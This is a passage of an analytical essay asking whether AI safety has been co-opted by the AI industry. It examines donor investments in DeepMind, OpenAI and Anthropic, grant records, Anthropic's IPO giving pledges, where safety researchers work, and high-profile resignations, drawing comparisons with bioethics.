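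Evans argues that the four principles make it "logically impossible to say no to anything", which is hard to reconcile with the two boards that resisted GAO's study on ordinary safety grounds. A board can use the principles to stop a dangerous trial, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to stop a whole line of research even if scientists conduct it safely.

Disclosure has been a weaker safeguard. In 2001 the Hastings Center's journal began requiring authors to report their financial ties, but the following year it published the task force's authors even though they withheld theirs. Elliott also thinks disclosure makes the payments seem normal without reducing their influence.

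Consultants say that they stop bad practices from inside companies. Elliott's friends in the business said they could give many examples if their confidentiality agreements allowed it. They may well be right, because a company has every reason to drop a bad plan quietly, but outsiders cannot count trials that never took place. Elliott had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised its funder. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's centre, however, told Boyce that they would soon publish findings critical of deCODE genetics, which had paid for the work.

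### Applying the five tests

Bioethics looks most co-opted in its choice of problems, since questions about a technology's purpose gave way to questions about consent and risk. But this change began in the 1970s, before the drug companies' gifts that Elliott described. If Evans is right, it happened because scientists wanted to avoid regulation and officials wanted usable rules. On the money test, the evidence against bioethics comes mainly from later years, and the known sums do not show that industry dominated the field's funding. Most bioethicists remained university employees, although their medical schools often depended on income from drug trials.

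In bioethics, people who wanted to protect research subjects won legal rights for them and a permanent place for their own profession, which Gamson would call a full response. Theologians who wanted a public debate about the ends of genetic engineering mostly lost their place in official discussions. Whether bioethicists can effectively oppose a company depends on their legal power. A review board can block a trial, but a member of a company's ethics board can only object or, like McGee, resign in public.

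In one respect, AI safety resembles bioethics more than it resembles the other three cases, because many of its experts advise or work for the organisations they judge. Confidentiality can hide both their successes and their failures. A researcher who says that an AI company dropped a dangerous plan after a private warning asks for the same trust as Elliott's friends.

The drug industry was selling medicines long before bioethics became a profession. When a bioethicist agrees with a client, it is at least possible to check what that person believed before the first payment. This check is harder to make in AI safety, because some of the people who worried about advanced AI founded companies to build it, and payment isn't needed to explain why they agree with those companies. Founders have far more power than consultants. They can cancel a product, which no member of Geron's ethics board could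 do, but they usually have much more to lose by cancelling it.

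## Money between AI safety donors and AI companies

Several of AI safety's biggest donors put money into the companies building advanced AI, years before those companies had any wealth to give back. These first large payments went in the opposite direction from the usual picture of co-optation, in which a movement's target pays its critics.

### Paying for a say in the companies

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI toward safety and "displace money that doesn't care". A company that can fill a funding round with investors who worry about AI's dangers doesn't have to take money from people who would push it to move faster.

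Tallinn joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with only about 1% of the company. Peter Thiel was the biggest early investor. *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a list of the safety community's contributions to AI companies, notes that DeepMind's founders were able to pitch to Thiel through a conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million, according to Sherwood News, and Tallinn's stake was too small to stop the sale.

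In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant made up about 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money itself. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work.

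Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Outsiders cannot easily establish what the seat achieved, because boards meet in private. Karnofsky later said that it let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, though he accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare. He left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's legal power made a seat valuable, but it was not enough to keep Altman out. He returned within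 days, and Toner lost her seat.

Some people in AI safety think the grant did harm by helping OpenAI get started. But OpenAI was already more than a year old, and Altman reportedly treated the offer as a friendly invitation rather than as money OpenAI needed. If so, the grant probably didn't speed OpenAI up much. It also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage, since a grantee that doesn't need the money doesn't have to obey the donor.

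Safety donors mattered much more to Anthropic, which the Amodeis and five others founded in 2021. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round and became an observer on its board. Moskovitz invested too. The largest early investment, $500 million, came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and counts AI safety among its priorities.

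FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. A safety-minded donor who buys a stake in a company has no guarantee that the next owner will share that concern.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes a private motive to protect Anthropic but leaves a charitable one, because the nonprofit will presumably have more to give away if the company does well.

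Tallinn has since told Semafor that "Plan A failed", complaining that people who worry in private avoid acting on their worries in public. The plan also could work only if a company needed a limited amount of money, and Anthropic's early backers helped it become able to raise vastly more. Its public share offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about 650 times the round that Tallinn led. Google reportedly plans to invest up to $40 billion, according to Sherwood News. Tallinn may have displaced money from investors indifferent to safety for a year or two.

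This doesn't prove that the investments were a mistake. Without them, Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI or raised the same money from investors who cared less about safety. Whether Anthropic has made the industry safer depends on what the company has done since.

### The wealth that is coming back

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. All seven founders had pledged in January to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put it at $112 billion, based on the November offering price. The latter title quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which makes clear that the pledges are not binding. The founders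 have not decided who will get the money or when.

Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all of their shares and still run the company. A special share gives them a combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering to help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

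Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests using the fund for large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, with workers whose jobs AI disrupts as the main example.

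The staff's own giving may matter more to AI safety. About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares, and the company matches each share they give with up to three more. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring another $53 billion in matching shares. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this giving costs the other shareholders.

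In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth of shares. Most must wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away the bulk of what they hold. Even then, the money may take a while to reach recipients, because many will use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out. Fore (2026) reported in August that the company's leaders worried about AI workers putting money before the mission.

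OpenAI's wealth reaches charity differently, through the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, this nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. The Chronicle of Philanthropy values the stake at roughly $130 billion, though most of it exists only on paper. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion over an unspecified period, and Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* describes a nearer-term pledge from 2026. An early round of $40.5 million went to nonprofits working on civic engagement and job training. Don Howard, who runs a California foundation for low-paid workers, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

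Most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, according to Inside Philanthropy, and by mid-2026 the foundation had not found an executive director. If a group that wants to halt OpenAI's research applied for a grant, the directors would decide whether to fund a campaign against a company that most of them also govern.

| Source | Value | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offering price | Founders can revoke it, and must hold most of their shares for up to a year |
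| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | Anthropic owns the fund and has given no timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and matches | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Most staff cannot sell or give until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion in October 2025 | Nearly all of it is OpenAI stock |

All four figures rise and fall with the value of the companies. The Anthropic founders' pledge tripled in value in nine months because the company's valuation rose. A charity expecting a share of that money would receive less if, for example, a government stopped Anthropic from releasing its next model.

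Nobody knows how much of this wealth AI safety will get. Charities for global health and animal welfare are preparing for it too, and many Anthropic employees favour those causes. The research grants the companies have announced so far mostly concern problems other than AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and has a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing.

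### What the grant records show

Records of past AI safety grants look very different. One researcher's tally, posted in July 2026, lists 79 itemised grants since 2005, totalling $763.6 million.

| Type of funder | Amount | Share | Largest funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private philanthropy | $415.4 million | 54.4% | Open Philanthropy, $176.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144.0 million |
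| Governments | $339.0 million | 44.4% | UK AI Security Institute, $159.0 million, and the UK research agency ARIA, $74.0 million |
| AI industry | $9.2 million | 1.2% | AI Safety Fund |

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the leading AI companies. Its $9.2 million overstates the companies' share, because philanthropists, including Tallinn, helped set up the fund. Even the full amount would be a remarkably low price for buying the field through grants.

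Before 2023, philanthropists paid for almost all AI safety work. Since then, Britain, Canada, Australia and other countries have set up government AI safety institutes. This government money is the best evidence against the view that the field depends on people with a stake in AI companies, though it should be discounted somewhat. Several of the figures are announced budgets, not money already paid out, and Canada's covers five years. Government institutes also spend much of their budgets on their own staff, so campaign groups and small nonprofits can't count on any of the money.

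The tally is also one person's collection, covers recent years much more fully than early ones, and contains no grants for 2026. It undercounts Open Philanthropy, whose annual totals for AI safety add up to about $304.5 million, against $176.8 million in itemised grants. Using the larger figure would lower the industry's share to about 1%. The government figures may include some company money, since the compiler flagged an overlap between OpenAI and the Alignment Project, a British research programme.

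None of these corrections changes the picture much, but the tally leaves out two things that could. One is what companies spend on their own safety teams. Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. No company publishes a comparable total, but even fifty researchers at $1 million a year each, including their computing, would cost five times as much in one year as the AI Safety Fund has given in total. The other is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to one safety team, which might have been worth more than all the grants if OpenAI had kept it.

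The tally also omits gifts funded by company shares. One per cent of what Anthropic's employees have pledged, including the company's match, would be about $760 million, roughly the total of all the grants in the tally. AI safety has taken almost nothing from AI companies, but it could therefore get most of its money from their shares within a few years, even without corporate grants.

For most of the time since 2021, the AI safety field's biggest private donors have also been part-owners of Anthropic, a company the field is supposed to keep in check. Open Philanthropy, FTX, Tallinn personally and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, account for about $345 million of the tally, or 83% of all the philanthropic money. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, as did the main backers of Open Philanthropy and FTX. Their fortunes came from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency, and some of the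 grants are older than Anthropic, so this was not the AI industry's money.

Those donors also put more money into Anthropic than into the AI safety field, since FTX's $500 million investment in the company exceeds all the philanthropic grants in the tally combined.

### Coefficient Giving and the problem of one big donor

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It had long advised one couple and now wanted to attract other donors. It reorganised its grants into 13 funds on subjects such as global health and AI safety. Any donor with more than $250,000 a year to give can join these funds. According to Pollard, the organisation has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014.

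*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The July tally puts the share at 23%, or about a third if the annual totals replace the itemised grants. Nonprofits that cannot get government money depend on Coefficient Giving more than these overall shares suggest. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

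A group that relies on one donor can lose nearly all its income at once, which makes long-term research hard to plan. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their developers, had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over several years. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and that it kept operating on its savings. These figures may exaggerate the drop in funding, because a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant as revenue in a single year. The tax filing does not explain the fall.

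The concentration of funding also affects which projects get started. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small project that built tools for safety researchers, wrote in May 2026 that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down the project's request for $1 million, and AI companies then released similar tools. The founder is not a neutral source, and Coefficient Giving may have judged correctly that the companies would build the tools anyway. But one refusal would matter less if the field had several large donors.

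Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. In an October 2025 post, "AI safety and security need more funders", quoted by Transformer, it conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic funding and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." The new funds could undermine that expectation if Anthropic's employees give their money to Coefficient Giving because it already has the expertise. The number of donors would then grow without adding to the number of people who decide how the money is spent.

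The personal ties to Anthropic have also grown closer. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this has influenced any grant, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Some of these nonprofits refuse such donations.

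A donor's stake in Anthropic can matter even if the donor never threatens anyone. An essay that circulated among effective altruists in March 2026 describes a cycle in which the movement sends people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they give to organisations whose work seems sensible to them. An Anthropic employee would probably consider it sensible to test Anthropic's models, but probably not to shut the company down. Jenkins and Eckert found the same selection in civil rights funding, and in both cases every donor could be sincere.

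Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports an accusation that the selection has already begun. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says that Coefficient Giving does not fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with that explanation, but Coefficient Giving may instead dislike street protest or doubt that the group is effective. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the rejected applications.

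### Did fear of catastrophe serve the industry all along?

Critics outside AI safety often draw a harsher conclusion, that the whole idea of AI catastrophe was useful to the companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with cigarette makers. From 1953, tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives talk about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out civilisation. According to Kayser-Bril, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only ones who can control what they have made.

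The evidence for this is mostly timing. Kayser-Bril notes that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing larger models, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the act.

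The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people racing to build superhuman AI and the people warning about it share a family of beliefs about humanity's distant future, and often the same rich patrons. In their view, the two groups belong to one camp, and the quarrel between them draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms.

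Kayser-Bril's version doesn't fully fit the early history. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies did not invent the idea to escape the AI Act. They could still have used it, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed its power than plotted together. But the dates fit another explanation equally well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a machine that could hold a conversation would have made politicians and researchers more worried about where AI was heading, whatever the companies said.

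Many AI companies opposed laws based on fear of catastrophe, although the theory implies that they should welcome or at least tolerate them. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI and others lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act came into force with duties for the makers of general-purpose models, despite pressure to weaken it. Companies can talk about extinction at almost no expense, and the 2023 statement did not commit its signatories to any particular action, but complying with laws meant to prevent extinction would cost them much more.

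Gebru's argument holds up better against these objections because it does not require anyone to be insincere. The funding record supports the claim that the two sides share patrons, but it does not support treating them as one. People with the same beliefs and donors can still want opposite things, and some people who warn about AI want the companies to stop. Grant totals also do not show that concern about catastrophe took resources from work on present harms, since Moskovitz and Tallinn might otherwise have given that money to malaria prevention or kept it.

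### The result of the money test

On the evidence up to 2026, AI safety depended on a few donors but not on the companies. Governments supplied over two-fifths of the grants on record, and the industry's direct share was tiny. The main private donors had an interest in Anthropic's success, which counts toward co-optation on this test. But they acquired that interest by trying to influence the company, and they were funding the field before it existed. This order of events fits the hypothesis that AI safety was part of the industry from early on better than the hypothesis that the industry absorbed it later.

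It is less clear whether work that would hurt the companies goes unfunded. Elmore's complaint is one piece of evidence that it does, but Tallinn, a large investor in Anthropic, has paid for criticism of the company and for a campaign that would have slowed it down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies on their safety practices. It has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though it still ranks Anthropic first and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 call for a pause.

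The test will be harder to pass from 2027, when most of Anthropic's employees become free to give. The March 2026 essay on the funding cycle makes predictions that people can check by 2031. If the worry is right, more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding will come from Anthropic shares, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.

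## Where AI safety researchers work

AI companies have given AI safety groups little money directly, but they hire from those groups. If most of the field's experienced people worked for frontier AI companies, the field could depend on those companies even though its grants come from elsewhere.

### How many people, and who counts

In the most detailed count, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed more than a hundred organisations and estimated how many full-time staff at each work on AI safety. The total came to about 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. Slightly more than half did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Grouping the entries by employer gives these figures:

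| Employer | Technical staff | Other staff | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 20 | 10% |
| Governments | 51 | 85 | 12% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 17% |
| Nonprofits and smaller companies | 332 | 331 | 61% |

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found far more safety staff inside the companies, though she wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might still fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the column's count of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 25.

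Most of this gap probably comes from differing definitions of safety work. McAleese looked at research agendas, published work and staff pages, and guessed how many people worked full-time on technical safety or governance. Mentat points out that Olson's column did not define "safety". The word can cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, policy work and the policing of abusive users. Fortune (2024) counted only OpenAI researchers who try to ensure that more capable future systems do not cause a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, thought about 16 such people remained out of roughly 30, which is close to McAleese's figure of 15 technical staff.

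The narrow definition suits a study of co-optation better, because people who stop chatbot users from running scams were mostly never part of the movement. But McAleese's numbers are probably too low even on that definition. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 McAleese listed. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising past totals upward, and calculated that the current total might be missing a third to a half of the field. Ryan Kidd, who runs the field's largest training programme, MATS, estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 people work in the field.

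These counts still give rough limits on the companies' share of the field. Replacing McAleese's figures for the same companies with Olson's 373 raises the share from 10% to about 28%. The higher figure is almost certainly too high, because it combines a broad count inside the companies with a narrow one outside them. With Kidd's totals, 373 people would be between 9% and 19% of the field. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of safety staff they have in each role.

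Research papers show a similar pattern. One group used a language model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 and found 2,328 on AI safety. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of them, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, together at most a tenth of the total. But companies publish a lot of their safety work on their own websites, so these counts understate their output.

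The companies probably employ well under a third of the field, and safety staff make up an even smaller share of the companies' employees. The companies' new jobs are increasingly commercial. According to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

### Where MATS graduates go

MATS began in late 2021 as a pilot with five participants. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, and three-quarters of fellows then stay for at least another six months. By January 2026 it had trained 446 people. Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that 80% of them had permanent jobs in AI safety, including independent researchers living on grants.

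That 80% doesn't distinguish jobs at Anthropic from jobs at universities. Two other sources give better information on how many graduates end up making AI more capable. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 1.4% said they were working on capabilities. Of three who described such work, two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. A separate manual check of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships found around 4.5% at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Both figures are rough, but neither suggests that the programmes mainly supply capabilities researchers.

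Defenders of these programmes also argue that they improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme sends 500 graduates into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, so the programme helps safety even though half its graduates work on capabilities. This assumes that the ratio is what matters. If safety research mainly needs more time before very capable systems arrive, 500 extra capabilities researchers do harm by shortening that time, however many people work on safety.

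The companies have more influence over how safety researchers are trained than their share of jobs would imply. MATS mentors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and MATS lets mentors design their own selection tests. Applicants who want to work with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, spend about ten hours on a small research project of their own. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. Kidd thought it accepted about 2% of applicants, compared with roughly 7% at MATS. So a young researcher who never takes a job at one of these companies may still have learned from a company employee which problems are worth studying.

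### Pay and computing power

Safety researchers at the frontier companies earn the same as their colleagues in capabilities. Kidd put typical pay for a new hire a couple of years earlier at about $370,000 and guessed, without private data, that many mid-level people now make more than $1 million. Pay at nonprofits varies widely. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers upwards of $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR AI were getting perhaps $100,000 to $170,000. Nonprofits also can't offer shares in a company whose value might triple in a year.

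The gap in computing power matters less for some kinds of research than others. MATS budgets up to $12,000 of computing per fellow, and most fellows spend much less. Researchers who study a model's inner workings can use freely downloadable models, which Kidd described as roughly equal to the leading models of the recent past. But Kidd thought research on how a weaker AI system might supervise a stronger one did need evidence from the most capable models, because some of the worrying behaviour appears only in them.

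That weakens the claim that serious safety research has to happen inside a company, but doesn't refute it. Outsiders can also pay to use a company's latest model, but they usually can't inspect or retrain it. Some outside work relies on company goodwill too, since MATS accepts donated credits for using commercial models.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. It has been cautious about jobs at AI companies, telling readers that such a job could be the best option for some of them and harmful for others. But its job board listed openings at these companies under AI safety and described its selection as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems".

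Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the field, complained to 80,000 Hours staff that some of the jobs they listed had little to do with safety. OpenAI's openings included IT support and a software engineer to build "powerful AI systems and products", and Anthropic's included a technical product manager. Ellen argued that most readers knew little about the companies' records and would assume somebody had checked whether the jobs did any good. 80,000 Hours removed one listing. Nine months later, Ellen found most of the others unchanged and published the complaint.

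In 2024, after several people left OpenAI's safety teams, other critics asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. 80,000 Hours kept listing the safety and security jobs and replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. That is a reasonable rule for a job board, but it is hard to reconcile with describing the jobs as "handpicked".

80,000 Hours, an adviser outside the industry, was in effect recruiting for it. No company seems to have asked for this, and many people at 80,000 Hours sincerely thought that safety-minded staff would improve the companies. This is plausible for someone who joins an alignment team, but much less so for someone who works in IT support.

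### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Some people who used to decide which safety work to fund now work at Anthropic, including Holden Karnofsky. He has argued that a company that takes the risks seriously can develop protections and keep them while staying competitive, and that rivals can then copy these protections and governments can require them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, in November 2025, to help design the character and values of its Claude models. Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building had a significant chance of ending humanity's future, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that none of them had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith joined anyway, expecting that work on Claude's behavior could make the situation somewhat safer.

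It would be hard to argue that Anthropic had bought Carlsmith's silence, at least when Carlsmith joined. Carlsmith's reasons require only that the work be useful and that somebody worse might otherwise do it, so they could hold even if Anthropic were not a good company. But the same reasoning could justify staying through almost any decision the company made, unless an employee decides in advance what would be a reason to leave.

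### The case for working inside

Kidd's argument for having a safety-minded company near the frontier is that customers won't accept a much worse model because it is safer, but might accept a slightly worse one, especially if the alternative were more likely to empty their bank accounts. By selling such a model, the company would show that its safeguards were practical. Rivals would then lose their excuse for leaving them out, and regulators could require them. Kidd did not think this justified the current race, which "seems very reckless", and said the companies' main reason for being at the frontier was to make money.

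The argument works only if the safer company stays close to the leaders, so it has to keep building more capable models. If its rivals respond by speeding up, the safer company may have made the race worse before anyone copies its safeguards.

Other arguments concern what an individual employee can do. An employee knows what the company is planning and can blow the whistle. Capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with a colleague who worries about it. People who know the safety teams say they can win arguments, particularly when the company has its own reasons to agree. No company wants its chatbot to help somebody build a biological weapon, for instance, so winning an argument about that is weak evidence of influence.

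### The case against

The oldest objection is that safety staff lend their company legitimacy. Ellen called this "align-washing". A company can point to its alignment team when politicians propose stricter rules, and can use the team to attract idealistic engineers who then work on something else. This can happen even if all the team's research is excellent.

Owning shares gives employees a second reason not to oppose their company's decisions. Someone whose savings are mostly in company stock loses money if the company delays a product, and may lose more by criticising the company after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it.

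The pressure may not have disappeared. In October 2026, New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, lists ties between shares and non-disparagement agreements among their concerns, and describes leaders who listened carefully and promised changes but did not act. Eight people who left are a poor sample of those who stayed, but they are well placed to describe the consequences of speaking out.

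Safety work can also help the company build more capable models. RLHF, the standard example, made chatbots useful enough to sell. Kidd was "50-50" on whether it sped up AI unnecessarily, and thought somebody else would soon have developed it. If so, the researchers who developed it brought the commercial boom forward by perhaps a year or two.

The case for taking a job at an AI company depends a good deal on the job. Access to unreleased models and a real say over safeguards are good reasons to take one. A job that offers neither seems much more likely to be for show, although the person in it could still become a witness if the company did something reckless.

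### The February 2026 departures

In February 2026, several safety-related departures became public within about a week. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported them under a headline about top researchers quitting and warning of risks. The best-known departure was that of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that the letter also described "constant pressures to set aside what matters most".

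Among the other cases, the newsletter Memorandum lists Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in a New York Times essay criticising the company's advertising plans, and an OpenAI vice-president whom the company dismissed after disagreements over an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that the dismissal was related to those disagreements. The company also broke up its seven-person Mission Alignment team and reassigned its members. In all, two people had resigned in protest, over different complaints, which is weak evidence of an exodus.

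The journalist Jacob Silverman goes further, charging that researchers who resign on principle mostly move to rival companies. Sharma, by contrast, left to study poetry, according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*. A longer list of well-known departures is evenly split between researchers who moved to rivals and those who did not.

| Person | Left | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
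| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020 to 2021 | Founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, then the AI company Thinking Machines |
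| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Poetry |

Half of these moves were to another AI company, so "mostly" is too strong for this group. The list is far too short to estimate a rate from, and it probably undercounts moves to rivals, because a researcher who quietly changes companies gets less attention than one who publishes a warning.

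Silverman's charge looks stronger if senior staff are given more weight. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Leike co-led its main alignment team and Amodei was its vice-president for research. All three stayed in the industry after leaving OpenAI. Several others who became full-time critics had held less senior posts.

Researchers who move to a rival may still have been sincere about why they left. Leike left OpenAI saying that safety had taken second place to products, and somebody who believed that might sensibly prefer Anthropic. But the move still put Leike's expertise to work for a company racing to build the same technology. Some people later leave the rival too. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2026 and quit in September with a public warning. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the warning drew 159 million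 views.

### The result of the employment test

By every available count, most AI safety staff work outside frontier AI companies. Some people, such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith, have joined these companies, and others, such as Kokotajlo and Brundage, have left. Those who leave can speak publicly, as Sharma and Hitzig did, though some have had to risk a great deal of money to do so. By this test, these points are evidence against co-optation.

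The companies have a stronger hold on the field's most experienced people than on its staff as a whole. They pay more than nearly any nonprofit, control the most capable models, and employ many of the mentors who train newcomers. Even if most safety researchers remain outside the industry, the minority inside could still set much of the field's direction.

The counts do not show whether the companies' share of the field has grown. One participant remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2015, when a single company team would have been a large part of the field. McAleese's graphs cannot show the change either, because they assume that every organisation has had its present size since its founding. The companies' share may therefore have been higher ten years ago than it is now, which would count against the view that the industry gradually absorbed an independent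 field.

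## How AI safety research agendas changed

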